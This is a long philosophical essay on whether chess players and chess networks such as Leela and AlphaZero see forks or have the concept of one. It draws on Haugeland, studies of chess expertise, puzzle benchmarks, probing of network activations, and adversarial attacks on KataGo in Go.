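Haugeland's own solution depends on two kinds of skill. Mundane skills are what people need to play, such as telling a rook from a bishop, moving a piece along a diagonal or noticing a check. Constitutive skills are abilities to tell whether what one has found accords with the rules that make the game what it is, which he called constitutive standards. Each kind of skill requires the other, because nobody can check a position against the rules without knowing which pieces are in it, and without rules there would be no chess pieces to find.

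The rules of chess could expose a false fork. Suppose a spectator at the back of the hall reports that White's knight on c7 is forking the king on e8 and the rook on a8. Her friend, who has a better view, says that Black has just moved the rook there from b8 and that it is White's turn. Both reports could be true of pieces of wood on a board, and Haugeland held that the findings of mundane skills never conflict by themselves.

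The reports conflict here because the rules forbid players to leave their own king in check. A knight on c7 would already have been giving check when Black moved the rook to a8, and that move would not have ended the check. At least one of the reports must be mistaken.

The rule doesn't determine which one, so the spectators look for more evidence. The score sheet shows that White last moved a bishop to c7. That would explain Black's reply, since a bishop there attacks b8. In Haugeland's phrase, the other findings "gang up" on the fork. The spectator looks again, sees a bishop, and takes back what she said.

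Taking back her report also helps to solve the disjunction problem. She could have avoided admitting an error by saying that "fork" had always meant "a knight or bishop on c7 with a king and rook nearby". Instead, she let the rules and the other findings count against her report, so it was a mistaken report about a fork. The same applies to a near-fork: someone who says that a knight on c7 is forking a king on e8 and a rook on b8 has to withdraw the claim once they remember how knights move.

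For this to work, people have to be committed to the rules. If the spectator had decided that players may leave their kings in check, she could have gone on believing that she saw a fork, but then no finding could have counted against another. The rules must also exclude something that people could recognise if it happened, which Haugeland called the excluded zone. Players can easily picture a white knight attacking the black king with White to move, and because the rules of chess exclude this position, a report of it is a sign that something has gone wrong.

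In Streetlight's *Reading for Feburary* (2016), an online reading group on Haugeland's essay "Pattern and Being", a contributor describes someone who plans a chess game in their head and claims that a phone plays the next move each time it rings. Nothing the phone does could show that the claim is wrong, so the person isn't recognising chess moves in the phone.

Real players do sometimes leave their kings in check, and then both spectators could be right. Haugeland answered that illegal moves are conceivable but, strictly speaking, not possible. This matches what players do when they notice such a move. They put the rook back and Black chooses again, rather than treating the move as a surprising new fact about chess.

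### Whether the rules could be wrong

Jackman agrees with Haugeland that recognition needs general standards, but objects to how Haugeland protects them. In Haugeland's account, findings can be incompatible with each other, but never with the standard that exposes the conflict. Haugeland accepted that people can revise their constitutive skills, but said that doing so changes the game. Jackman replies that people may have misunderstood the game they were already playing. For example, if all cats turned out to be robots, we would have been wrong to think that cats are animals, whereas Haugeland's view seems to imply that there had never been any cats.

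Jackman finds the view more plausible for actual games, but it has a problem even there. The en passant rule lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just advanced two squares as if it had advanced only one. A club player who has never heard of the rule will protest the first time an opponent uses it. When someone shows her the rule book, she learns that she was wrong about chess, and nobody would say that she had been playing a different game correctly for years.

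Haugeland could reply that the standards belong to the practice of chess, and that she was committed to that practice even though she had misunderstood part of it. This is a good reply for chess, because people invented the rules and the community can decide what they are. Whether there is a fork still depends on the position on the board. The reply is less helpful for cats, since no community can decide what cats are.

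Pierre-Normand, another contributor to the group that Streetlight started, reads Haugeland more generously. If a bishop seems to have moved illegally, he says, the piece may be a rook, we may have misjudged the move, or we may be wrong about the rule. No further rule determines which explanation we should choose. Astronomers faced a similar choice twice. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, they kept Newton's laws and found Neptune, but they eventually had to replace those laws to explain Mercury's orbit.

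Jackman's objection applies directly to chess networks. If part of a network treats some squares a bishop's move away as squares a knight can reach, on a strict reading of Haugeland it might be dealing with a different game. It is better to say, with Jackman, that the network is playing chess and part of it has the knight's move slightly wrong.

### Animals and computers

Haugeland denied that animals and computers have genuine intentionality, the property of being about something in one's own right. A frog that snaps at small flying objects may have excellent mundane skills, but it doesn't hold flies to any standard of what a fly must be. A chess program can check whether a move is legal more reliably than any person, but Haugeland complained that computers don't give a damn. A program applies the rules without being committed to them, and has nothing at stake in getting the position right.

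It is hard to say what commitment adds. A robot could read the board through a camera and, when its reading would make the last move illegal, look again, find that the "knight" on c7 is a bishop, and correct itself. It would then have done everything the spectator did. Haugeland explained commitment largely by what people do, such as holding on to the rules under pressure and refusing to accept a result that breaks them, and the robot does both. He could reply that the engineers care about the rules and the robot doesn't, but if caring is more than this behavior, he would need to explain why perceiving a fork depends on it.

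Adams and Maher are more open than Haugeland was to the idea that animals' experiences are subject to a standard of accuracy. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators, and some evidence suggests that adults punish infants for false alarms, though other researchers have questioned it. If adults do this, the monkeys' experiences may be subject to a standard of accuracy that the monkeys themselves enforce, without having to think about accuracy.

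Temple combines Haugeland's theory with Camp's less demanding account of concepts, and proposes that representation develops first, then concepts, then metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. Temple uses Haugeland's theory to explain what is distinctive about human reason. This suggests that a creature could fall short of Haugeland's standard and still have concepts, so his doubts about computers would not by themselves show that a network lacks the concept of a fork.

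### Correction by self-play

AlphaZero's training changes the network in response to its errors, which seems to be what Adams and Maher require. Whether it passes their test depends partly on what we count as the system. Once training ends, the network's parameters are fixed, so if it misjudges a fork and loses, it will misjudge the same position in the same way again. The network alone therefore fails, but the network together with its training program can change its own behaviour and has a much better claim to pass.

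AlphaZero also has an independent check on its mistakes. Suppose that it plays both sides of a game and its search misses, for both sides, that a distant bishop guards the forking square. The fork wins a rook, the forking side wins the game, and training reinforces the mistake. AlphaZero is then like the tournament hall in which everyone is wrong. But the bishop's capture is legal whether or not the search finds it, and in a later game the search may find it. Self-play can therefore expose errors that both sides share. Haugeland wanted objects to provide this kind of check and thought that agreement alone could not.

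The search even produces something like the spectators' disagreement when the policy favours the jump to c7 and the simulations show that it loses a knight. However, the program averages the values it finds instead of treating the results as incompatible, and it can do so without any of the values being false.

The network also doesn't hold positions to the rules. The surrounding program removes illegal moves for it. If someone gave the network the position that the spectator reported, with a white knight on c7, the black king on e8 and White to move, it would return move probabilities and an estimate of who will win, as it does for any other input. It has no output for "this can't be right". A programmer could add a check that rejects such positions, but the network would not have learned that check.

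Training penalizes the network for wrong predictions about who will win. That penalty is a standard of accuracy, so Burge's complaint about usefulness does not apply to it. But no part of the formula compares anything in the network with whether there is a fork. The vervets, if the evidence is right, punish a false leopard alarm because there was no leopard, whereas training changes a false fork signal only if the signal contributes to a bad prediction or a bad choice of move.

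Self-play can therefore give a network's internal signals a more definite meaning, but only where a confusion would affect those predictions or choices. During training, mistaking a rook on b8 for one on a8 must have hurt the network's results many times, so a signal that survived training probably distinguishes them, unless later layers or the search made up for the confusion. But a legal position with four white knights, three of them promoted pawns, hardly ever occurs. If the signal goes up in such a position when there is no fork, the training history may give us no grounds for deciding whether the signal represents forks and is wrong here, or never quite represented forks.

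## How human players see relations between pieces

Strong players say they see forks, but they might say the same if they had inferred the fork too quickly to notice. Psychologists have tried to distinguish seeing from inferring by testing what players remember, where they look and how their brains respond. If a player registers an attack without looking at either piece, or while trying to ignore it, deliberate inference is a less likely explanation. The best-known experiments use whole positions or checks rather than forks, so applying their results to the knight on c7 requires some care.

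### Five seconds with a position

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began this research in the 1940s. He showed players an unfamiliar position for a few seconds and asked them to set it up again from memory. *Expert Memory* (Gobet, 1998) reports that de Groot's grandmaster placed 93% of the pieces correctly, while his weakest subject, a good club player, placed barely half.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After five seconds with a position from a real game, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. With the pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master therefore didn't have a better memory in general. Chase and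 Simon proposed that he took in chunks of pieces, much as a reader takes in words instead of letters.

To find out what the chunks contained, Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying positions that stayed in view. They assumed that a player picked up one chunk with each glance at the original. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds, so in the memory test Chase and Simon treated any longer pause as the boundary between two chunks. They then checked whether consecutive pieces in a chunk attacked or defended each other, stood on adjacent squares, or had the same colour or type.

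Chase and Simon's results give little support to the idea that players store forks as chunks. A chunk for a fork would have to include a knight and the two pieces it attacks. Pieces in a chunk were usually related in several ways, such as defending each other and standing side by side. Attacks turned up more often than chance only when the attacker stood next to its target, and a knight never attacks an adjacent square. Of the master's 77 chunks, 47 contained a chain of pawns. Chase and Simon also picked out the 18 strongest attacks in his positions. In 11 of them, he had put at least two of the attacking pieces in the same chunk, but he rarely included the pieces under attack.

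The results from scrambled boards support the same conclusion. The rules of movement apply wherever the pieces stand, so a scrambled board is full of attacks. In Chase and Simon's counts, two random pieces were about twice as likely to be in an attack relation on a scrambled board as on a real one, roughly 7% against 3%. Yet the master's advantage disappeared on scrambled boards, so it must have come from familiar arrangements, not from attacks as such. He may still have seen the attacks, since people can notice a relation without using it to organise what they remember.

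Three players is a very small sample, and later work revised some of the findings. Gobet and Simon confirmed the two-second boundary in *Expert Chess Memory* (1998), but their masters had much larger chunks. Lane and Gobet (2011), in *Perception in Chess and Beyond*, mention chunks of up to 15 pieces in a study that used a computer screen. The master in 1973 averaged only 2.5 pieces per chunk, perhaps because he had to pick up real pieces and could hold only a few at a time.

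Masters also keep some of their advantage on scrambled boards. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined 28 samples, with a total of 903 people, from fields including chess, music and programming. The correlation between skill and memory for random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for weak results that researchers may not have published. For games alone, the uncorrected correlation was 0.42. Sala and Gobet attribute the advantage to experts knowing more chunks, a few of which turn up by chance even on a scrambled board. They count the result as evidence against theories, including Dreyfus's, on which experts take in a situation as a whole, because the pieces on a scrambled board don't form a whole.

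### Spotting a check

Unlike a memory test, a check-detection task keeps the pieces in view, and the player only has to say whether one of them attacks the king. Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, gave this task to ten experts, ten intermediate players and twenty novices. Each trial showed a nine-square board with a black king in a top corner and one or two other pieces (rooks, queens or knights). The players began by looking at the centre square, which was always empty.

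Experts answered in 0.86 seconds on average, intermediate players in 1.09 and novices in 1.21. The experts answered without moving their eyes in 16% of trials, compared with fewer than 3% for the other groups. When the experts did move their eyes, they looked at the gaps between pieces more often than the others did. Experts can therefore pick up an attack without looking directly at the attacker or its target. They may still be inferring the attack, because someone who recognises a knight and a king from the corner of their eye can still reason about how knights move, and 0.86 seconds is long enough for a well-practised step.

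A companion experiment from the same year made inference look less likely. The king faced two possible attackers, one of them red, and the player had to say whether the red piece gave check and ignore the other one. Colouring a piece helped novices, who now had only one attacker to think about, but it didn't help experts. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) explains that the experts also suffered interference when the red piece was harmless but the other piece gave check. They registered what the second piece attacked even though they had every reason not to work it out.

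The effect resembles the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word "green" appears in red, because they can't help reading the word. According to a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2015), the results suggest that experts process the pieces holistically and not one by one. But the interference only requires experts to register both attack relations at once, not to merge them into a whole. The comparison with Stroop also weakens the case for perception, since the interference there comes from the meaning of a word. Reading is automatic for most adults, but understanding "green" still requires the concept of green, so an automatic response to a check might be conceptual too.

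In *Playing chess unconsciously*, Kiesel, Kunde and colleagues (2009) flashed up a chess position before each one that players had to judge, and masked it so that nobody consciously saw it. Experts, but not novices, answered faster when the hidden and visible positions both contained a check or both lacked one. This is hard to describe as deliberate inference. But it also isn't seeing in the sense that matters to the dispute over high-level perception, because a check doesn't look like anything to a player who is unaware of it.

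### Two attacks at once

Reingold and Sheridan's own experiment comes closest to testing how players see a fork. It used double checks, in which two pieces attack the king at once. Like a fork, a double check involves three pieces and two attacks, and a player must notice both attacks to find it. Eighteen experts, with an average rating of 2231, and 24 novices had to find a double check as quickly as possible among six small boards arranged in a ring. Each board had a king in one corner and two other pieces. One board contained a double check, two contained a single check and three contained none. The pieces on a board were visible only while the player was looking at it, so players could not inspect the next board in advance.

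In half of the trials, letters replaced the usual symbols, with N for a knight and K for a king. The average times to find the double check were:

| | Usual symbols | Letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 3.63 s | 4.75 s |
| Novices | 4.93 s | 5.54 s |
| Experts' lead | 1.30 s | 0.79 s |

Letters change how the pieces look but not what they attack. If experts relied only on knowing how the pieces move, letters should have slowed them down no more than they slowed novices. Reingold and Sheridan also analysed how long each player's first look at a board lasted. With the usual symbols, experts' looks were shorter than novices' across nearly the whole range of durations. With letters, only the experts' longest looks were still shorter. Reingold and Sheridan conclude that experts have a fast skill that depends on the familiar appearance of the pieces, and a slower one that doesn't.

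However, experts may be faster at recognising the knight symbol, which they have seen far more often than novices have, rather than at seeing attacks. They would then be faster with symbols and lose most of that advantage with letters, even if they worked out the attacks in the same way as everyone else.

Replacing the pieces with letters also reverses the thought experiment about the two friends whose knights move like bishops, because it keeps the rules and changes the shapes. The experts were still 0.79 seconds faster with letters, so part of their skill must depend on something other than familiar shapes, even though the loss of speed fits the view that players see only a V with a horse's head at its point.

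### Recognising pieces and recognising patterns

Bilalić, Langner and colleagues, in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, tried to separate experts' knowledge of single pieces from their knowledge of arrangements. Eight experts and 15 novices lay in a brain scanner and looked at full boards, half of them scrambled. In one task, they judged whether the board had exactly four knights and bishops. In a control task, they judged whether it had exactly 15 pieces of any kind, which didn't require telling the kinds apart.

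The experts did better only when they had to find knights and bishops. Eye-tracking, which worked for only five experts and six novices, showed that the experts looked straight at the relevant pieces, while the novices also looked at others. The experts still had an advantage on scrambled boards, where knowing the usual arrangements didn't help. Bilalić and colleagues think this is because experts can recognise single pieces from the corner of the eye, which makes the simpler explanation of the letter experiment more plausible.

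In the scans, recognising single pieces went with activity where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, and recognising patterns went with activity in the collateral sulci, two grooves on the underside of the brain. This suggests that experts have two different skills, and seeing a fork could draw on both. But people can count bishops without noticing an attack, so the scans don't show how experts recognise attacks.

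Reingold and Sheridan cite a 2013 study in which experts' brain responses to chess positions differed from novices' within 240 milliseconds. That is very little time for step-by-step reasoning, though a practised judgement might begin that early.

### The same fork on the other side of the board

The mirror image of the fork on c7 is a knight on f7 attacking d8 and h8, where Black's queen and one rook begin the game. Experienced players know both forks well. They may have learned to see a single pattern that can occur in two places, or they may have learned each fork as a separate pattern.

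Lane and Gobet defend a theory on which players learn forks on different squares as separate patterns. CHREST, a computer model of chess players' perception and memory, stores each chunk as particular pieces on particular squares, so it would need a separate chunk for each fork. Linhares and Freitas objected in 2010 that experts recognise abstract similarities that don't depend on exact squares. They gave the example of a position in which every piece could shift sideways or up and down, yet experts told them it remained "the very same position". Linhares had already proposed a related view, that players build their understanding of a position from a small number of abstract roles, such as "attacks the king".

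Lane and Gobet reply that shifting the position down and to the left leaves the black king without a legal move, which turns a win for White into a draw. This is true, but it concerns the result of the game rather than what a player sees. A fork near the edge of the board may work when the same fork in the middle doesn't, but both are forks, and a player might see them as the same.

Lane and Gobet's experimental evidence is more convincing. When Saariluoma swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered the pieces in those quarters less well. In another study, players who had learned a checkmate pattern in one corner couldn't apply it to the mirror image. Gobet and Simon found in *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions* that players remember mirror-image positions less well than the originals, and concluded that each chunk is a specific pattern in a specific place. Swapping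 left and right preserves every attack and defence, so players who remembered only those relations should have recalled both versions equally well.

Experts probably have plenty of room in memory to store forks square by square. A knight can attack two squares at once in 836 ways on a chessboard, so a fork of king and rook has 1,672 versions. Reingold and Sheridan cite an estimate that an expert knows about 300,000 chunks. But players could store only the versions they had met often, so they should notice a fork on c7 or f7 more quickly than one in an unusual place, such as a knight on h4 attacking a king on g6 and a rook on f3. If they noticed both equally quickly, that would be evidence that they store something more abstract.

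Lane and Gobet concede part of this point. Someone who learns that a pawn on d4 can take a knight on e5 should be able to apply this to a pawn on e4 and a knight on f5, and storing chunks by square prevents this obvious generalisation. CHREST uses attacks and defences to decide where to look next, but this knowledge is separate from its chunks. Human players may work similarly, with memories tied to particular squares and a more general ability to notice attacks. The check-detection results fit this, because experts were fast on tiny boards that didn't correspond to any definite part of a real one. However, the kings in Reingold's experiments stood in corners, so the players could have treated each board as the corner of a full one.

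If players see forks through chunks tied to particular squares, their perception doesn't group a fork on c7 with one on f7, and they would need the concept of a fork to connect them. If they see forks through the roles of the pieces, perception alone could group them. The evidence favours chunks tied to squares for remembering whole positions, but it doesn't settle how players notice a single attack.

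### Whether the concept is needed only for learning

A player might need a concept to learn to see something, but not to see it afterwards. In *Perceptual Learning and Reasons-Responsiveness*, Jenkin describes how this could happen. A novice looks at a group of pieces and believes, because of the rules of chess, that a certain move is available, but may not yet see the pieces as a chunk. After many repetitions, the novice's visual system stores a rule that when these pieces stand on these squares, this chunk is present. The visual system then applies the rule to what the eyes take in, and the player experiences the chunk without relying on the belief. A master can therefore see the chunk before forming any belief about the move.

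In Jenkin's account, beliefs affect vision only slowly, through training. Even Jerry Fodor, who held that vision works independently of belief, accepted that beliefs can affect it in this way. Many philosophers and psychologists reject the stronger claim that what people believe now can change what they see now. One reason to reject it is that the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when people know the lines are the same length.

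Jenkin needs to show that masters see the chunks and don't merely judge that they are there. Part of the evidence is that the fusiform face area is more active in masters than in novices when they look at chessboards. This brain area responds strongly to faces and, in bird or car experts, to birds or cars. The finding suggests that masters recognise something visually, but what they recognise could as easily be a chain of pawns as a fork. Jenkin also cites research on blindfold chess which found that tasks occupying players' visual imagination interfered with their memory of the board, but verbal tasks did not.

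Jenkin also relies on Chase and Simon, but goes beyond their data in inferring that masters group pieces into available moves, such as castling, checks and double attacks. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were pawn chains, castled kings or clusters of pieces of one colour, and he rarely grouped attackers with their targets. The finding that experts couldn't ignore a check is better evidence that players learn to see attacks.

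If the visual rule works without the belief that helped to create it, the knight on c7 should keep looking like a fork to the two friends after they agree that it moves like a bishop, until enough practice builds a new rule. An experimenter could test this by teaching experts the new move and then repeating the task with the red piece. If a knight that would have given check under the old rules still slowed them down, their current beliefs about the rules could not explain the delay, though a habit of thought might.

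Even if Jenkin is right, players may not need the concept of a fork to learn to see one. The belief that starts the process is about a move, such as the knight going to c7 and attacking the king and rook. To have that belief, a learner needs the concepts of a knight and of attacking, but need never have thought of forks as a category. Jenkin also allows that the belief may only direct the learner's attention to the right pieces. If so, a training program that highlighted those pieces thousands of times might have the same effect on someone who had never learned the rules.

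The concept of a fork could still help a learner group cases. Jenkin's rules specify where the pieces stand, so nothing in a rule for c7 connects it with a rule for f7. A coach who calls both cases a "fork" gives the learner a reason to treat them alike and to look for forks on other squares.

There is better evidence that players can see an attack without using the concept of attack at that moment. Experts registered checks they were trying to ignore, and even checks they weren't aware of. But they all had the concept of check, and a conceptualist such as McDowell could say that the concept operated in their trained perception whether or not they called on it. Jenkin leaves open whether the visual system represents the stored rule or only behaves in accordance with it. If it represents the rule in a sentence-like form, then on Quilty-Dunn's view of concepts the chunk may involve a concept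 after all.

People can also have the concept without the trained perception. The novices in the double-check experiment chose the right board more than 99% of the time, so they knew what a double check was, but they took longer than the experts to find it. Having the concept is therefore not enough to see attacks as quickly as an expert does. Testing whether it is necessary would require someone who had learned to pick out attacks without ever acquiring the concept. People who play chess well have nearly always had someone explain these ideas to them, whereas a network that learns from self-play receives no explanation of forks.

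## What strong play shows about concepts, and what it leaves open

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a chess programmer say of a rival's program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing the program's queen around the board. The program used many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

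People talk about chess networks in the same way. If Leela forks on c7 when this wins a rook, but not when a queen guards the square, it is natural to say it knows a good fork from a bad one. Dennett's example shows that such a description can predict a program's moves well even if nothing inside the program corresponds to it.

### Information without representation

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agreed with Dennett that a system can contain information it does not represent, but wanted to know where that information is. One answer is the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Suppose a program for diagnosing faulty circuits checks the capacitors only after confirming that the power supply works. While it checks the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is fine, even if its memory contains no record of this. Similarly, a chess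 program might consider its least valuable pieces first and the queen only if it finds no good move with the others. If it scores moves by how aggressive they are, few early moves by the other pieces will score well, so the queen will come out too soon.

Information can also lie in the environment. Directions to Cummins's house might consist only of left turns, right turns and numbers of intersections. They lead to the house, but you have to follow them or trace them on a map to find out where it is. Similarly, a program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the program's queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that the program's early queen moves are then really the opponent's goal.

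Even if the program contains an instruction to bring the queen out early, Cummins denies that it believes it should do so. In his view, it executes the rule without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled. To have the belief, the program would need a representation that it could use as a premise in reasoning and test against evidence.

### Winning forks by counting pieces

An engine can play winning forks without any state that represents a fork. Suppose it tries every sequence of three moves (White's, Black's and White's again) and adds up the pieces at the end. With a white knight on b5, the black king on e8 and a black rook on a8, the knight can jump to c7. Black then has five legal replies, all king moves, and after each one the knight can take the rook. None of White's other ten legal moves wins anything by force, so the engine plays the fork. If Black also has a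 queen on d8, the queen can take the knight, so the engine rejects the jump. Given enough time to search deeper, the engine could play every winning fork.

This engine never checks whether one piece attacks two others. It would go through the same steps to trap a rook or win a pinned queen. Once it has tried all of Black's replies and Black loses the rook after each one, it has the information that Black cannot save the rook, but only in the program's flow of control. The fact that the knight attacks two pieces at once is in the environment, in the rules and the layout of the board.

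The engine plays forks that work and avoids those that don't, but it does not distinguish forks from other ways of winning a rook. It therefore fails discrimination, the least demanding test for having the concept, although someone who saw only its moves might credit it with an excellent grasp of forks.

### Playing without search

A network that chooses its move in a single pass cannot win the rook this way, because no program puts the knight on c7 and tries out the replies. If the network favours the jump only when c7 is unguarded, the difference must come from what it computes from the current position. Play without search is therefore a better test, but not a conclusive one. The network might execute a rule, in Cummins's sense, that favours the jump whenever certain pieces stand on certain squares. It might also look ahead within the pass, as Jenner and colleagues found Leela's network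 does to some extent.

Researchers usually test a network without search in one of two ways. They play the move to which the policy gives the highest probability, or they run the network on the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best value. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes the second method as emulating a search one move deep. With this method, the network evaluates a position in which the knight is already on c7, attacking the king and rook. The policy's task is harder because it must favour the jump while the knight is still on b5 and attacks neither.

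*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares several networks, including AlphaZero and an older, convolutional Leela network, on 10,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. A puzzle counts as solved only if the network finds every move of the winning sequence. Monroe and colleagues later tested Leela's transformer on the same puzzles.

| Puzzles solved | Policy only | Value of each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
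| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela, convolutional | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |
| Leela, transformer | 93.5% | 97.2% | not tested |

Differences of a point or so between the two groups' results mean little, because the groups also got slightly different scores for the same network. But AlphaZero's policy clearly needed search to solve many puzzles that Leela's transformer solves without it.

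Ruoss and colleagues also trained their own network, with 270 million parameters, to predict how Stockfish would rate each move. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, about as many as AlphaZero with search. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in its training data, so it could not have reached that score by memorizing whole positions. However, a new position can contain a familiar fork, such as the one on c7, and a network of this size is easily large enough to store all 1,672 knight forks of king and rook separately.

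By 2026, Leela's transformer did so well on these puzzles that Monroe and colleagues suggested the field might need new tests. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, gave its policy 100,000 puzzles and found that it solved 93.9%. On a set of puzzles that people find very hard, with ratings of 2400 or more, it solved 60%. Miłosz and colleagues also measured how often it found forced checkmates of different lengths:

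| Length of the mate | 1 move | 2 moves | 3 moves | 4 moves | 5 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Winning the rook on a8 takes two white moves, like a mate in two. If forks are about as hard as mates of the same length, the network should rarely miss a simple fork. The decline with length could equally well be because the network learned many short tactics as separate patterns or because it looks ahead but not very far.

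### Near misses and irrelevant changes

Puzzles are a poor test of whether a player can tell a good fork from a bad one, because they always contain a win. A solver who moved the knight to c7 without checking whether anything guarded the square would still get every puzzle right where that fork is the solution.

Miłosz and colleagues found that a network can improve at puzzles while becoming much worse at chess. They trained a copy of Leela's network further on puzzles alone, and its puzzle score rose from 93.9% to 96.8%. But its playing strength fell by about 258 Elo points, and it lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. It may have learned to play tactics that don't work, but the results don't establish this as the reason.

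A more informative test is to change a position slightly so that the tactic stops working. Monroe and Chalmers tried this on a position where Black could trap a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. Their network's policy gave the push a probability of 37%. When they removed White's pawn from b2, the trap no longer worked, and the probability fell to 4.76%. The network's estimate of Black's chance of winning also fell, from 40.3% to 17.1%, although White now had one pawn fewer. A network that only counted pieces would have raised its estimate. This is strong evidence that the network responded to whether the trap worked, but it covers only one position, which Monroe and Chalmers chose to illustrate their network's strengths.

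Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a position where BT4, the Leela transformer, preferred another move to mate in one. White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4's policy gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed White's own pawn from g2, which seemed to have nothing to do with the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%.

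A good test of forks would include changes that matter, such as moving the black queen from h6 to d8, and changes that don't, such as adding a white pawn on f2. If the network responded correctly to both kinds of change across many positions, its play would be much harder to explain by an association between the jump and a few familiar squares.

### Hex positions that require a concept

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, built positions that a program could win only by using a particular concept. They studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom of the board with an unbroken chain, and White tries to connect the left and right sides.

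The bridge, a basic pattern in Hex, works much like a fork because the opponent has only one move to deal with two threats. It consists of two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect the pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other.

Lovering and colleagues tested seven useful patterns, including the bridge, with 100 boards for each. On each board, they put the pattern in a random place, connected it to the player's edges, extended the opponent's chain until it was about to win, and then added stray pieces. In a bridge test, White fills one of the two cells, and the program loses unless it fills the other.

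The threat of losing matters because the program's training rewarded it for winning but not for winning quickly. In one position it was certain to win, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Lovering and colleagues found that it passed fewer tests when they left out the opponent's threat, and they attribute this to its taking a longer route to victory. For the same reason, if Leela ignores a fork in a position it is already winning, that does not show that it missed the fork.

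By the end of training, the program could use all seven patterns to win. It did worse on two patterns that show where not to play, such as cells that cannot affect the result whoever fills them. It still filled a useless cell in 25% of those tests. But a wasted move often doesn't change the result of a won game, so training may not have discouraged such moves.

Lovering and colleagues then compared the program's play with the results of probes, small models trained to predict from the network's activations whether a pattern was on the board. The probe results broadly matched the program's play. The probes did worse on the two patterns about useless cells, which the program also handled less well.

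More surprisingly, the program began to play the patterns better during training before the probes began to detect them better, and it passed the tests with search before its policy could pass them alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search finds a pattern first, and that the network then learns it by learning to predict the moves that search selects. If so, the early program resembled the engine that counts pieces, in that it could exploit a bridge while its network still had little that represented one.

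Lovering and colleagues did not test whether the network's failures to recognise a pattern caused the program's mistakes. They also acknowledge that a program could pass all seven kinds of test by blocking whichever chain the opponent was about to complete. The program's scores differed between patterns, which suggests that the patterns mattered too, but the differences were small.

The same problem could arise with forks, since a network that favoured any safe check attacking a rook would also play the knight to c7. Tests would need to include forks that don't give check and forks by every kind of piece.

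### Rings in Go

We can learn more from a program's failures than from its successes when the position is easy for anyone who has the general concept. The best examples come from Go, in which players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, defends its groups extremely well in ordinary games, so it seems to have a general grasp of when a group is in danger.

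*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack worked even when KataGo's search used ten million visits per move, so more search was not enough to stop it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

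The rules of Go are the same for rings as for other groups, so a player who understands why other groups are in danger can apply the same idea to a ring, by looking for the empty points around it. KataGo must have relied on something that matched this idea for the shapes it usually encountered but not for rings. Its ordinary games could not have revealed the difference, however well it played them.

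KataGo's developer tried to fix the weakness by training the program on positions from the attacks. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new version of the attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer then added positions from that attack too, but another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 visits per move. The extra training probably helped, since the attacks succeeded less often than they had against the original program. But the researchers considered all the new shapes easy for a person to handle. A person who understood the mistake with the first ring would not need separate training on oblong ones.

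Not every failure is evidence that a system lacks a concept. Strong chess players sometimes overlook forks, and nobody concludes that they don't know what a fork is. Leela's trouble with five-move mates is weak evidence about whether it has the concept of checkmate, because those positions are hard for people who have the concept. KataGo's failures are stronger evidence because the positions are easy, extra search did not prevent the failures, and they reappeared in a new form after training.

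Researchers could look for similar failures with forks, for example by testing a fork from an unusual square such as h4, or a position with four white knights. Ruoss and colleagues ran a broader test of a small version of their network on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. The network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539. Forks work the same way in this game, but the network also faced unfamiliar openings, so the fall does not show that it was worse at forks.

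If a network missed forks in unusual places but found them on c7, it would probably have learned familiar patterns and not a general notion of a fork. Success would be harder to interpret, because the engine that counts pieces would also play the unusual forks correctly by applying the rules afresh to every position. A network that looks ahead within a single pass might also work out that it can win a rook, without representing what the fork has in common with others. Its moves could be the same whether or not it had the general notion, so researchers also have to examine its activations.

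## Testing for concepts with probes

An engine that tries every sequence of moves can play forks correctly even if nothing inside it represents a fork. To find out whether a network does represent forks, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept's value from the network's activations. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether White has a fork, that layer contains information about forks in a form that a small model can extract.

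### From positions to a score

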